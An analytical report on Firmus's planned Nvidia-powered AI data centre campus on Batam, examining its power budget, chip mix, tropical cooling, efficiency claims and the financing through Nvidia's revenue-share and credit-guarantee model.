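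Firmus has not worked at either speed before. Epoch AI estimates that the much smaller Melbourne hall began operating at least ten months after Firmus ordered the chips. Batam should benefit from that experience and from DayOne's record of building on the island, but the longer timetable is still more believable.

### Start-ups in place of hyperscalers

Firmus intends the campus mainly for AI-native companies, its term for young businesses that depend on AI for their products and lack a strong credit rating. It will also sell to larger enterprises and independent software vendors. These customers will share the site, whereas in Melbourne one customer, probably Meta, took nearly all the chips.

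Sharing the campus spreads the risk. If the Melbourne customer left, Firmus would have an almost empty hall, whereas losing one of twenty customers in Batam would leave much less space empty. But each of those customers is more likely to fail than Meta, and start-ups tend to depend on the same pool of venture capital. If investors lost interest in AI, many start-ups could run short of money at once. Firmus would also have far more contracts to negotiate and renew.

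NVIDIA cites Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI as examples of demand for this kind of capacity, but does not describe any of them as a Firmus customer. All three provide computing for developers and other businesses that build with AI. If a company like these rented capacity from Firmus, it would pay the rent largely from its own customers' payments, so Firmus's income would depend partly on businesses it had no contract with.

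The division between Batam and Australia is not strict. In September, NVIDIA (2026) listed Firmus among the partners whose Australian sites would serve start-ups, universities and researchers as well as larger companies. By November, Sean had named OpenAI alongside Meta as a Firmus customer. OpenAI is an AI company, but it is far larger than the "up and comers" Rosenfield said he wanted to help.

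Rosenfield told Murdoch that large companies get computing power more cheaply because they have "great credit ratings", and that the deal would "level the playing field a little bit". That difference in price can be large. Epoch AI estimates the Melbourne site's cost at US$1.6 billion. If Firmus borrowed the full amount, each extra percentage point of interest would cost US$16 million a year, or about US$0.10 for each of the site's 161 million annual GPU-hours. A lender that charged five points more because the customer was a start-up would therefore add about US$0.50 per GPU-hour to the roughly US$2 needed to recover the site's cost over five years.

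Nvidia argues that emerging AI companies have often been unable to get any financing for computing power, even when they were ready to make long-term commitments. Rosenfield's account implies that start-ups could already rent capacity and that Nvidia's support will make it cheaper. If Nvidia is right, many of Batam's customers could not otherwise have rented on this scale, and the campus depends much more on Nvidia's support than Rosenfield's account implies.

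### How large the campus would be

Firmus did not specify whether 360 MW is the IT power or the supply for the whole site, including cooling. It is probably the IT power, because it comes to about 2.1 kilowatts for each of the 170,000 accelerators, close to the 2.2 kilowatts of IT power per accelerator in Melbourne. The table assumes this and compares the campus with four sites whose IT power Epoch AI has estimated.

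| Site | IT power | Size of Firmus's Batam campus in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, United States | 946 MW | 38 per cent |
| DayOne's Nusajaya campus, Johor | 473 MW | 76 per cent |
| Oracle's site at Nongsa, Batam | 72 MW | 5 times as large |
| Firmus's Melbourne site | 41 MW | Nearly 9 times as large |

Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, was the world's largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. Batam would be well over a third of its size, but Firmus does not expect to install the last of its chips until 2028, when the largest sites will probably be bigger. Firmus's description of the campus as "among the largest" AI developments in Asia-Pacific is fair, although DayOne's own campus in Johor is larger.

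The campus would make a bigger difference to Indonesia. *Govt eyes Nvidia investment to increase data center capacity* (Lempp, 2026) gives the country's data centre capacity as 580 MW and the government's target as 1,300 MW. If Firmus completes the 360 MW campus, it will supply half of the increase.

### Reactions in Indonesia and Australia

Li Claudia Chandra, deputy head of BP Batam, welcomed the announcement. She told Batam Pos that it showed growing trust in the island as a site for global-scale AI infrastructure and that the project would strengthen Batam's position in the digital economy. In the national press, *Australian start-up Firmus to build Nvidia-powered data center on Batam* (Juwita, 2026) described the campus as one of the region's largest.

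Two weeks later, Indonesia's senior economy minister hoped Nvidia would help pay for the national expansion, Lempp reported. The minister put the cost at around US$1 million per megawatt, or up to US$720 million in total, and did not say how much Nvidia might cover. His estimate is much too low for AI data centres, since NeutraDC-Nxera's site at Kabil is costing nearly US$11 million per megawatt. The Firmus deal is also a poor model for Nvidia funding, because Nvidia announced no direct investment in the Indonesian site.

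In Australia, the announcement raised the question of whether Firmus would neglect its projects at home. According to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific, Firmus said when it signed the Melbourne contract in March that Australia was on its way to becoming a major "exporter of AI tokens" (the units of text that AI models process). Less than four months later, it planned to install about three times as many accelerators in Indonesia as in Melbourne and Tasmania combined.

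Rosenfield said the Indonesian project would not delay Firmus's Australian projects. w.media listed planned sites in Tasmania, Victoria, New South Wales, Western Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. Money from Batam could eventually help pay for them, but in 2027 Firmus would have to finance and install chips for Batam while still expanding in Australia. When Rosenfield spoke, the company had not yet finished its first large Australian site.

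## The chips, the power they draw and the cooling

The June announcement lists three Nvidia platforms for Batam: Grace Blackwell, Vera Rubin and Vera. It gives a total of up to 170,000 accelerators but no breakdown by platform. The mix matters because a Vera Rubin rack can draw about 50% more power than a Grace Blackwell rack, and 360 MW is not enough to run 170,000 Vera Rubin GPUs at full power.

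### The three platforms

Nvidia sells these systems as racks, tall cabinets of chips wired together to work as one machine. A Grace Blackwell rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs (central processing units), which run ordinary software and pass work to the GPUs. The GB300s in Melbourne belong to the Grace Blackwell platform. A Vera Rubin rack has the same layout with newer chips, 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs.

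The third platform, Vera, has no GPUs. According to NVIDIA, one rack holds up to 256 Vera CPUs and can run more than 22,500 sandboxes (isolated environments in which AI agents run and test code) at once. The AI model still needs GPUs, so the CPU racks support the other two platforms.

Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory and can do up to 35 quadrillion calculations a second in the low-precision format Nvidia quotes for training. According to a preliminary Nvidia datasheet from June 2026, that is 1.6 times the memory and four times the training speed of the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip. A full rack has 20.7 terabytes of this memory. The datasheet said each GPU could read its memory at 22 terabytes a second, but Nvidia's product page now gives 19.2, which is 13 per cent less.

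The gain in output per megawatt matters more to Firmus, because its power supply is limited. In July 2026 NVIDIA reported that CoreWeave, another neocloud, had run the DeepSeek-R1 model on a Vera Rubin rack and produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as on Grace Blackwell. This was measured on working hardware, but for only one model. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a gain of up to 30 times over the GB300 on another model, but the research firm SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result.

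Even a threefold advantage for Vera Rubin would make Grace Blackwell a poor use of scarce electricity in 2028. Vera Rubin racks were already running at several cloud companies by July 2026, so Firmus will probably use them for most of the Batam data centre.

### What counts as an accelerator

In its announcement, Firmus spreads the 170,000 accelerators across all three platforms, including Vera, which is a CPU. CPUs are not normally counted as accelerators, so either the total includes some CPUs or Firmus worded the announcement loosely.

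Nvidia has also counted its GPUs in two ways. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* explains that a Rubin GPU is a single package containing two large dies, or pieces of silicon. Nvidia first called the Vera Rubin rack NVL144, after its 144 dies, then renamed it NVL72, after its 72 packages, and described this as a branding change. The GPU count for Kyber, a later rack design, went from 576 to 144 in the same way.

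The 170,000 GPUs in Batam are probably packages rather than dies. If they were dies, Batam would have only 85,000 Rubin GPUs as Nvidia now counts them. Nvidia was already counting packages in its June datasheet, and Firmus seems to do the same. Firmus says it builds in modules called HyperCubes, each with 32 racks. Eight modules would hold 18,432 GPU packages, which matches the roughly 18,400 GPUs ordered for Melbourne. Sixteen would hold 36,864, almost exactly the number planned for Tasmania.

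### Which mixes fit 360 MW

The 360 MW works out to about 2.1 kW for each of the 170,000 accelerators, which has to cover the chip and its share of the CPUs, network switches and storage. The table compares this with rack figures from Nvidia and the Melbourne site, and assumes that all the accelerators are GPUs and that the 360 MW is IT power.

| Hardware | Power per rack | Power per GPU | Needed for 170,000 GPUs | GPUs that fit in 360 MW |
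|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's inference test | 125 kW | 1.7 kW | 295 MW | 207,000 |
| Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's design figure | 150 kW | 2.1 kW | 354 MW | 173,000 |
| Grace Blackwell, Melbourne estimate | About 160 kW | 2.2 kW | 379 MW | 162,000 |
| Vera Rubin, Nvidia's inference test | 136 kW | 1.9 kW | 321 MW | 191,000 |
| Vera Rubin, with Nvidia's power management | About 164 kW | 2.3 kW | 386 MW | 158,000 |
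| Vera Rubin, maximum design power | 227 kW | 3.2 kW | 536 MW | 114,000 |

The two test figures come from NVIDIA and show the power it set aside for each rack during inference (running a trained model). They exclude much of the surrounding equipment. The Grace Blackwell design figure comes from NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, which allows 1.2 MW for a group of eight racks. NVIDIA uses the 227 kW maximum for Vera Rubin to plan a rack's power and cooling, and actual use is usually lower.

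A campus made up almost entirely of Grace Blackwell GPUs would fit within 360 MW. At Nvidia's design figure, 170,000 of them would leave 6 MW to spare, so Firmus could replace only about 5,000 with Rubin GPUs running at full power. An even split between the two platforms would need about 457 MW if the Rubin half ran at maximum power and the Grace Blackwell half drew as much as in Melbourne.

Including Vera CPUs would make the numbers easier to reach. If each CPU used an assumed 0.5 kW, including its share of the rack (not an Nvidia figure), 103,000 Rubin GPUs at full power and 67,000 Vera CPUs would use about 358 MW.

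Counting the CPUs inside the Vera Rubin racks as accelerators gives an even closer match to the 360 MW. Each rack would then contain 108 accelerators and draw 2.1 kW for each at maximum power. About 1,574 racks would hold 170,000 accelerators and draw 357 MW. This may be a coincidence, since it leaves only 3 MW for networking and storage and none for separate Vera racks. Still, the maximum of 170,000 accelerators could include only about 113,000 GPUs.

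A cautious planning figure from Supermicro, which builds Nvidia servers, gives an even lower estimate. The company's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 MW for every 1,152 Rubin GPUs, so 360 MW would support about 83,000, although the 5 MW may include cooling.

The campus will most likely consist mainly of Vera Rubin racks, with between 114,000 and 158,000 GPUs and some Vera CPUs. To reach its estimated income of US$25 billion to US$30 billion over six years, Firmus would need to earn US$4 to US$5 per GPU-hour with 114,000 GPUs, compared with about US$3 with 170,000, unless the CPUs bring in a good part of the income.

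### IT power or total power

Firmus has not said which of the two the 360 MW is, and the match with Melbourne's power per accelerator is only weak evidence for IT power, because Melbourne runs only Grace Blackwell. The electricity supply is better evidence. DayOne has contracted for about 450 MW of grid capacity at Kabil, and if all of it serves Firmus, the ratio is:

450 MW ÷ 360 MW = 1.25

That is a realistic power usage effectiveness (PUE) for a new data centre in this climate. JTC, Singapore's industrial land agency, reports a PUE of 1.25 for a new data centre at Tuas, which it calls the most efficient multi-tenant data centre in the region. NVIDIA also gives 1.25 for liquid-cooled Blackwell systems, and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. The 72 MW that DayOne quotes for its other Batam campus, at Nongsa, is also IT power.

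If 360 MW were the total, a PUE of 1.25 would leave 288 MW for the computers, or 1.7 kW per accelerator. That is well below the Melbourne figure, even though the newer chips need more power. The 360 MW is therefore more likely to be IT power alone. However, DayOne may have other tenants at Kabil, in which case the 1.25 figure would be of little use.

On this reading, Firmus has 90 MW for cooling and electrical losses. SemiAnalysis estimates that cooling usually takes 60 to 80 per cent of the electricity that does not reach the computers, so it would use 54 to 72 MW. PUE is normally an average over a year, while the grid connection has to cover demand on the hottest afternoon. If the cooling needed more than its share then, Firmus would have to slow some of the chips or use its own generators.

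A PUE of 1.1 would bring the total down to 396 MW, 54 MW less than at 1.25. That would save about 0.47 terawatt-hours a year if the campus ran constantly. Firmus could use the spare power to run more chips if DayOne had built enough electrical equipment and cooling for them.

### How Nvidia DSX manages a limited supply

Nvidia DSX is a set of designs and software for building and running an AI data centre. Its reference design for Vera Rubin, released in March, standardises the layout of the power, cooling and control systems (Nvidia, 2026). Racks share dimensions and connections, so an operator can install a new generation without redesigning the hall. Nvidia offers the same architecture for sites from 100 MW to several gigawatts, a range that includes the 360 MW Batam site.

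Before construction, engineers can use DSX Sim to build a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the site, and test how it will behave. Once the site is running, three other parts of DSX help control its power, as NVIDIA describes:

- DSX Flex turns a request from the electricity company, such as to cut demand for an hour, into a power target for the site.
- DSX Exchange carries that target, along with readings from the cooling and electrical systems, between programs that otherwise could not share data.
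- DSX MaxLPS adjusts the power limit of each GPU every few seconds, so that power one rack is not using can go to another.

MaxLPS has the greatest effect on the number of chips at Batam. Operators have traditionally reserved enough power for every rack to reach its peak at once, which rarely happens. In one Nvidia example, a 540 kW site run this way leaves 170 kW unused, enough for another rack. In tests, Nvidia cut the power reserved for a Vera Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kW without reducing its output, so 35 per cent more racks could share the same supply.

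Nvidia projects that MaxLPS will let a whole site run up to 40 per cent more GPUs, or 400 Rubin GPUs per megawatt of total power at a PUE of 1.1. The table's 2.3 kW comes from this projection. Without MaxLPS, one megawatt at the same PUE would support about 288 GPUs at maximum power, so the projection is consistent with Nvidia's rack figures. However, Nvidia was still testing Vera Rubin and offered the control software only as a developer preview.

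The saving also depends on how customers use the chips. Training a model keeps GPUs near their limits for long periods and leaves less power to share. If customers will mostly be training, Nvidia advises operators to build enough space, cooling and networking for the larger number of GPUs but install fewer at first. Batam's intended customers include companies that run models for others, which suits MaxLPS better. A large training customer would reduce the number of chips Firmus could run.

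DSX Flex could be useful on a grid as small as Batam's. Cutting the campus's IT load by 10 per cent would free 36 MW, nearly a quarter of the spare capacity PLN Batam had in October. Firmus has some experience of this kind of work. Its published timeline lists a 2024 project in Tasmania with the electrical equipment maker Eaton, which it calls its first live grid integration.

Sudden changes in load are a separate problem, because thousands of GPUs working on one model can start and stop together, causing swings in demand that affect a small grid. Vera Rubin racks contain capacitors that store 400 joules per GPU, enough to run it at full power for about an eighth of a second, and release the energy when demand jumps. The capacitors can smooth rapid swings, but if a large training job stopped for several minutes, PLN Batam would still face a sudden drop in demand.

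### How a HyperCube carries heat outside

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so at full load Firmus would have to remove about 360 MW of heat. The company's HyperCube is a liquid-cooled module designed around Nvidia's DSX plans. One module uses about 5 MW with Grace Blackwell chips, as in Melbourne, while its 32 racks would need 7.3 MW with Vera Rubin chips at maximum power.

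Heat leaves a liquid-cooled rack through two loops. Coolant flows through cold plates, hollow metal plates pressed against the chips, and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit. A heat exchanger in that unit transfers the heat to a second loop, which carries water to equipment outdoors. The two liquids never mix, so the operator can keep the one near the chips very clean.

The amount of heat the coolant removes depends on its flow and how much it warms up:

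heat (kW) = flow (kg per second) × 4.2 × temperature rise (°C)

Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes 4.2 kilojoules, so a 227 kW rack would need about 5.4 litres of water a second if the water warmed by 10°C. Air holds far less heat than water for the same volume, so fans alone could not realistically cool a rack like this.

Some equipment in the hall still needs cool air. Nvidia's DGX version of the Grace Blackwell rack uses both liquid and air cooling, and Firmus describes the HyperCube as "primarily" liquid-cooled. The air-cooled parts need a separate, colder loop, and keeping it cold in Batam almost certainly requires running chillers (large refrigeration machines) all year.

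Data centres release heat outdoors in two main ways. Dry coolers blow air over sealed pipes and use no water. Cooling towers evaporate water, and Motivair, a cooling equipment maker, ranks them as using the least electricity and the most water. DayOne's buildings for Oracle use cooling towers. Nvidia's reference design uses dry coolers, and Nvidia's cooling director, Ali Heydari, says in the company's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* that the design consumes no water. Firmus announced a liquid-cooled campus in June without specifying the outdoor equipment.

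The choice of cooling matters because Batam is short of water. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing all 360 MW by evaporation would take about 13 million litres a day, nearly twice what the Kabil estate now supplies to all its companies. Cooling towers would need more than that, because they also have to drain some water to stop salts building up.

### Cooling in a hot, humid climate

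Data centres are harder to cool when the outside air is warm, because heat flows more slowly across a smaller temperature difference. Batam's afternoons reach about 32°C throughout the year. Humidity also makes cooling towers less effective, because water evaporates slowly into damp air, but it doesn't affect dry coolers, which depend only on the air's temperature.

Outside air can cool warmer coolant more easily because the temperature difference is larger. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin racks to take coolant at 45°C, which is cooled by an outer loop at 41°C. On a 32°C afternoon, the outer loop is 9°C warmer than the air, so dry coolers can work. If the racks needed coolant at 35°C, the outer loop would have to be about 31°C. The air would then be too warm to cool it, and the site would need chillers or evaporative cooling.

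A gap of 9°C is still small. On a 21°C day in a milder climate, the gap would be 20°C, and dry coolers could remove the same amount of heat with roughly half the surface area. On Batam, Firmus or DayOne would need to pay for more dry coolers or for fans that move more air.

Nvidia expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year. It expects one in Arizona to need extra cooling for much of the year, and chillers on the hottest days. Batam never gets as hot as Arizona does in summer, but it has no cool season. Dry coolers could probably provide most of the cooling there, with chillers as backup and for the air-cooled equipment.

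The engineering society ASHRAE gives a PUE of about 1.10 for well-integrated liquid-cooled sites, compared with about 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional designs. The lower figure is possible on Batam with warm coolant, but the Singapore result of 1.25 is safer to plan around until an operator has run Vera Rubin racks for a year in the tropics.

### Firmus's efficiency figures

Most published figures for Firmus's efficiency come from the company or its partners. The lowest figures describe its older immersion system, which Firmus called HyperCube before it gave the same name to racks with cold plates.

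| Figure | System | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE of 1.03 | Immersion | Firmus's spokesperson | A single reading in Tasmania in 2021 |
| PUE of 1.03 | Immersion, Singapore | Singapore Economic Development Board | Claim |
| PUE below 1.05 | Immersion | STT GDC, Data Center Dynamics | Claim |
| PUE as low as 1.1 | Liquid-cooled HyperCube | FB Rice | Firmus's claim about existing sites |

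The Singapore Economic Development Board gives a PUE of 1.03 for Firmus's cloud service in Singapore, but Firmus's spokesperson attributed that figure to the earlier hall in Tasmania. Singapore is much hotter, so a reading from Tasmania doesn't show how the system performs there. STT GDC, which installed the immersion units in its Singapore buildings, and Data Center Dynamics both give a design limit of 1.05. The Economic Development Board also repeats a claim of up to 50 per cent less energy per GPU-hour.

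FB Rice's *How Firmus Technologies is delivering a cool solution in a hot market* reports a PUE of 1.1 and adds that Firmus loses about 40 per cent less power than air-cooled competitors. If "loss" means all the electricity that doesn't reach the computers, the two figures imply that those competitors have a PUE of about 1.17. That is far better than ASHRAE's range for traditional designs, so Firmus may have been measuring a different kind of loss.

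PUE can mislead even when measured correctly because, as SemiAnalysis points out, the fans inside servers usually count as computing equipment. If an air-cooled system's chips use 90 kW, its internal fans 10 kW and the building overhead 20 kW, its PUE is 1.2. A liquid-cooled version with no internal fans and 19 kW of building overhead has a slightly worse PUE of 1.21, but uses 109 kW in total instead of 120 kW. Firmus's immersion units also had a rating below 1.15 for total-power usage effectiveness, a measure that corrects for this problem.

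A year of meter readings from Melbourne would be the most useful evidence, but the hall there began operating only in about August 2026. Those readings would also overstate the efficiency to expect in Batam, because Melbourne has cool winters. The Next Web noted that Firmus's efficiency figures matter a great deal to the cost of training "if they hold at scale".

### The seawater study

In June 2025, Firmus signed an agreement with the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (MPA) to study modular AI data centres cooled by seawater along the city's waterfront (MPA, *MPA and Firmus Technologies to Study Seawater Cooling for Sustainable AI Infrastructure*, 2025). The MPA agreed to advise on where to put the intakes, how to manage the discharged water and how to keep shipping safe. The study would also assess what environmental analysis such a project needs. They announced plans for research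 and testing, but no results.

A heat exchanger could pass heat to the sea without evaporating any fresh water. The sea around Singapore and Batam stays at about 30°C, some 11°C cooler than Nvidia's outer cooling loop, and water carries heat away far better than air. *Taming the Terawatt Tsunami*, a presentation by Lee, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, sets a target of using seawater to cut data centres' water use by up to 97 per cent.

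Direct seawater cooling would need about 18 cubic metres of water a second to remove 360 MW of heat if the water warmed by 5°C, and all of that warmer water would return to the sea. Salt water also corrodes metal, and marine life clogs pipes. Kabil is on the coast, and using seawater directly would avoid the cost of desalination that Batam's authorities now want developers to bear. But the study covers Singapore's waters, and Firmus would need separate environmental work and Indonesian permits to use the method on Batam.

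## How Nvidia's revenue share and credit support work

Lenders readily finance AI chips that a company such as Meta has promised to rent for five years. The start-ups that Firmus wants as customers on Batam cannot give lenders that kind of promise, so Nvidia agrees to rent the capacity at a minimum price if nobody else will. In return, Nvidia takes a share of whatever Firmus earns above that price.

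### Why lenders want a five-year contract

Before they fund a neocloud's chips, lenders ask for a contract or guarantee from a hyperscaler with an investment-grade credit rating, meaning that rating agencies think it unlikely to default. The most common length is five years, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). With such a contract, a lender doesn't need to understand the AI market in depth and mainly has to judge whether a hyperscaler such as Meta or Microsoft will pay.

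CoreWeave's borrowing costs show how much such a contract is worth. CoreWeave pays 5.9 per cent on part of a US$8.5 billion loan backed by Meta, about 0.9 percentage points more than the yield on Meta's own bonds. In July 2026 its unsecured five-year bonds, which have no such backing, yielded about 10 per cent. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a rise in the interest rate from 5.62 to 10 per cent would cut a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8 to 5.4 per cent. Firmus is a smaller neocloud with a shorter record, and they expect such companies to pay even more than CoreWeave.

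Start-ups also want shorter contracts. Inference providers, which run trained models for other businesses, refuse to sign for longer than a year, according to Nishball and colleagues. Venture-funded companies want large clusters for short periods, to reach their next funding round before committing to more. Few neoclouds still rent by the year, and some of those ask for full payment in advance.

A growing neocloud also has a circular financing problem. Lenders want to see a customer, customers want proof that the neocloud can pay the deposits on the chips, and the investors who fund those deposits want to see customers and lenders first. In Melbourne, Firmus got around this by ordering the chips months before it announced the contract that would pay for them. Doing the same for a campus nine times as large would be much riskier.

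### A minimum price and a share of the rest

Nvidia calls its model "revenue-sharing and credit-support" and expects "a recurring, usage-linked earnings stream" from the capacity it supports. It gives no minimum price, percentage or contract length. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's partners have not disclosed the split either.

According to Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia makes a take-or-pay commitment, typically for six years, to buy computing power at prices agreed in advance. The neocloud can rent to others at a higher price, and both sides hope that Nvidia never has to buy. The neocloud keeps all the rent up to the agreed price, or floor, and shares the rest with Nvidia. Each neocloud negotiates its own terms.

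Firmus has not published its terms, so any calculation for Batam has to use numbers from elsewhere. SemiAnalysis gains if the market grows, because it sells advice to lenders considering these loans, an index of rental prices and a forecasting model. But its outline of the model matches what Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in August 2026: Nvidia guarantees to pay for a minimum portion of a data centre's capacity and takes a share of the rent above that threshold (Fortune, 2026). The outline is therefore reliable, but the prices are best treated as illustrations.

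In the example that Nishball and colleagues work through, a neocloud rents out a GB300 for US$6.75 an hour in its first year. The floor that year is US$3.68, and Nvidia's share of the excess is 40 per cent:

- Excess over the floor: US$6.75 − US$3.68 = US$3.07
- Nvidia's share: 40% × US$3.07 = US$1.23
- The neocloud's income: US$3.68 + US$1.84 = US$5.52

The floor and market rents both fall as the chips age. The floor averages US$2.36 over the six years, which implies an average of about US$2.10 over the last five. Nvidia receives about 18 per cent of all the rent. This implies an average rent of about US$4.30, of which the neocloud keeps about US$3.50.

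Nvidia receives this on top of the price of the chips. "In this model, we get paid twice," Kress said, according to Fortune.

Kress spoke of a portion of the capacity, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026) also describes Nvidia buying part of a facility's capacity. In the SemiAnalysis example, the floor covers every GPU-hour. The difference could matter a great deal to Firmus, because if Nvidia guaranteed only half the chips on Batam, the other half would earn nothing whenever Firmus had no customers for it.

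The best evidence on this point comes from Sharon AI, the other early partner, which is listed on Nasdaq and has to report important contracts. According to Tom's Hardware, Sharon AI's 12 June filing describes a six-year agreement for 72 MW of new capacity in Australia and up to 40,000 GB300s. Sharon AI put the total value of Nvidia's guarantee at US$4.88 billion, which Nishball and colleagues convert to about US$2.33 per GPU-hour.

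That conversion assumes the guarantee covers all 40,000 chips. If it covered half of them, the floor would be about US$4.66, more than the roughly US$4.00 a customer would pay on a six-year fixed-price contract. Nvidia is unlikely to promise to pay more than the market price, so its guarantee to Sharon AI probably covers most or all of the chips.

### How lenders decide what to lend

A lender considering one of these loans assumes the worst case, in which Nvidia is the only customer and pays the floor price. It then calculates the debt service coverage ratio:

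coverage = cash the project generates ÷ interest and principal due in the same period

Nishball and colleagues report that banks want a ratio of earnings after running costs to loan payments of at least 1.3, especially in the first few years. If a cluster would earn US$130 million a year after running costs at the floor price, the bank will accept loan payments of up to US$100 million a year. Such loans usually come to 70 to 80 per cent of the hardware's value. The interest rate should fall between the 5.9 per cent on CoreWeave's Meta loan and the 10 per cent on its unsecured bonds.

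By a rough calculation, a revenue floor at Sharon AI's level of US$2.33 per GPU-hour would barely support a loan of the usual size. Epoch AI's estimate for the Melbourne site is US$1.6 billion, or about US$87,000 per accelerator. If a bank lends 75 per cent of that at 7 per cent interest and Firmus repays it in equal instalments over six years, the payments come to about US$1.56 per GPU-hour. A coverage ratio of 1.3 raises the amount required to US$2.03. The floor would leave US$0.30 for electricity, staff and repairs, and electricity alone could cost US$0.20 or more.

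The neocloud still has to fund the other 20 to 30 per cent. If the Batam campus costs US$13.5 billion, an estimate based on Oracle's cost per megawatt, that share would be US$2.7 billion to US$4.1 billion. DayOne will probably pay for the buildings, so Firmus's part would be smaller, but still well above the US$1.35 billion it said in April it had raised. Nvidia's share purchases also help neoclouds cover the part of a project that lenders will not finance, according to *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026).

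The guarantee does not remove all of the lenders' risk, because Nvidia promises to rent working capacity and Firmus still has to install the chips and get them running. Nvidia may also attach conditions. In August 2026 it announced a US$105 billion guarantee for a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Kress later said that guarantee would take effect only once financing, land, power and computing equipment purchases were under way. Nvidia has not said whether Firmus's agreement has similar conditions. If it does, Firmus would need to line up financing and electricity before it could rely on Nvidia's promise.

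Nishball and colleagues say Nvidia has also begun to guarantee data centre leases. A guarantee on the Batam lease would protect DayOne, which otherwise depends on Firmus to pay the rent. None of the companies has announced one.

### What the guarantee costs a neocloud

For a neocloud renting on one-year contracts, Nishball and colleagues estimate an annual return of 25.4 per cent with Nvidia's guarantee and 40.7 per cent without it. If the neocloud has to rent everything to Nvidia at the floor price, its return is about zero or slightly negative. The lenders would get their money back, but the shareholders would earn little or nothing over six years.

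The gap between 25.4 and 40.7 per cent is the price of the guarantee. In the SemiAnalysis example, Nvidia takes an average of about US$0.77 of each hour's rent. Borrowing three-quarters of Melbourne's cost at 10 per cent interest instead of 5.9 per cent would add only about US$0.30 an hour, so a neocloud that could borrow at 10 per cent without the guarantee would be better off doing so.

The guarantee makes sense for a neocloud that could not borrow without it. Nishball and colleagues take this view, writing that without the guarantee "there would be no cluster". It fits less well with Rosenfield's hope of making price competition more equal, because Firmus's customers will pay rents high enough to cover both Nvidia's revenue share and the interest.

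Google, Amazon and Meta all design their own AI chips, and Nishball and colleagues think that Nvidia, besides earning a share of the rent, wants a broader set of buyers that do not. Such buyers already provide a large and growing part of its income. NVIDIA (2026) groups its sales to neoclouds, industrial companies and other enterprises separately from its sales to hyperscalers. In the quarter to October 2026, this group bought US$47.5 billion of data centre products, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, out of a total of US$107.6 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

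This aim may explain reports that Nvidia wants a say in who rents the chips. In late August The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some cloud companies to rent only to customers it approved. Nvidia also preferred many small start-ups to one large customer, according to IT之家's *规避反垄断审查，消息称英伟达暂停与多家AI公司的收益分成协议* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. Some Nvidia employees worried that the arrangement could draw scrutiny from antitrust regulators, and Nvidia paused some deals less than two months after announcing the model.

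Nvidia denied that it had paused the programme, and a spokesperson said the model was "still in place" and "continues to evolve due to high demand", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. The denial does not contradict the report, which concerned only some of the deals. Neither account names Firmus, but a right to approve customers would limit how Firmus could fill the campus. If start-ups were slow to sign, Firmus might not be able to offer the whole site to a single hyperscaler, as it did in Melbourne.

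### What Firmus expects to earn per GPU-hour

Running 170,000 accelerators for six full years would supply about 8.9 billion GPU-hours:

170,000 × 8,760 hours × 6 years = 8.94 billion GPU-hours

Dividing Firmus's estimate of US$25 billion to US$30 billion by that number gives US$2.80 to US$3.36 per GPU-hour. The true figure must be higher, because Firmus plans to install the chips gradually during 2027 and 2028. The table shows how much the start date and the number of GPUs affect the figure. The last three rows assume that Firmus installs the chips at an even pace over those two years.

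| Assumption | GPU-hours | Rent needed for US$25 billion | Rent needed for US$30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 chips running for six full years | 8.9 billion | US$2.80 | US$3.36 |
| Gradual start, six years counted from January 2027 | 7.4 billion | US$3.36 | US$4.03 |
| Gradual start, six years counted from the end of June 2026 | 6.7 billion | US$3.73 | US$4.48 |
| Gradual start from January 2027, with only 114,000 GPUs | 5.0 billion | US$5.01 | US$6.01 |

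In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues put the market rent for a GB300 at about US$4.00 an hour on a six-year contract and US$6.75 in the first year of a series of one-year contracts. At those prices, Firmus's estimate is reasonable and even a little cautious if the campus has close to 170,000 GPUs. With 114,000, the low end of the range that the power supply suggests, Firmus would need to charge well above the six-year price. That could still be possible, because the campus will probably consist mostly of Vera Rubin chips, which do more work than a GB300 and should rent for more.

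The estimate looks less reliable in its later years. A six-year contract at US$4.00 would fix the price until the early 2030s, but Firmus's intended customers mostly want short contracts, so Firmus would have to rent out each chip several times, at the market price each time.

Firmus would also have to pay Nvidia its share of the revenue. With Sharon AI's floor and the 40 per cent share from the SemiAnalysis example, Nvidia would receive about US$1.7 billion if customers paid US$25 billion, and US$3.7 billion if they paid US$30 billion. Firmus described the money as coming from offtake agreements, so its estimate probably counts the rent before Nvidia takes its share.

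### Whether Nvidia's promise counts as committed revenue

Firmus expects the US$25 billion to US$30 billion from "committed offtake agreements". Nvidia's guarantee is a commitment to take and pay for capacity, so Firmus could have included it in that total.

This is arithmetically possible. At Sharon AI's floor, Nvidia's promise for 170,000 chips over six years would be worth about US$20.8 billion, or 83 per cent of the lower estimate of US$25 billion. An average floor of US$2.80 would cover the full amount. Nishball and colleagues expect most neoclouds to negotiate more than the US$2.36 in their example, so a floor of US$2.80 is possible.

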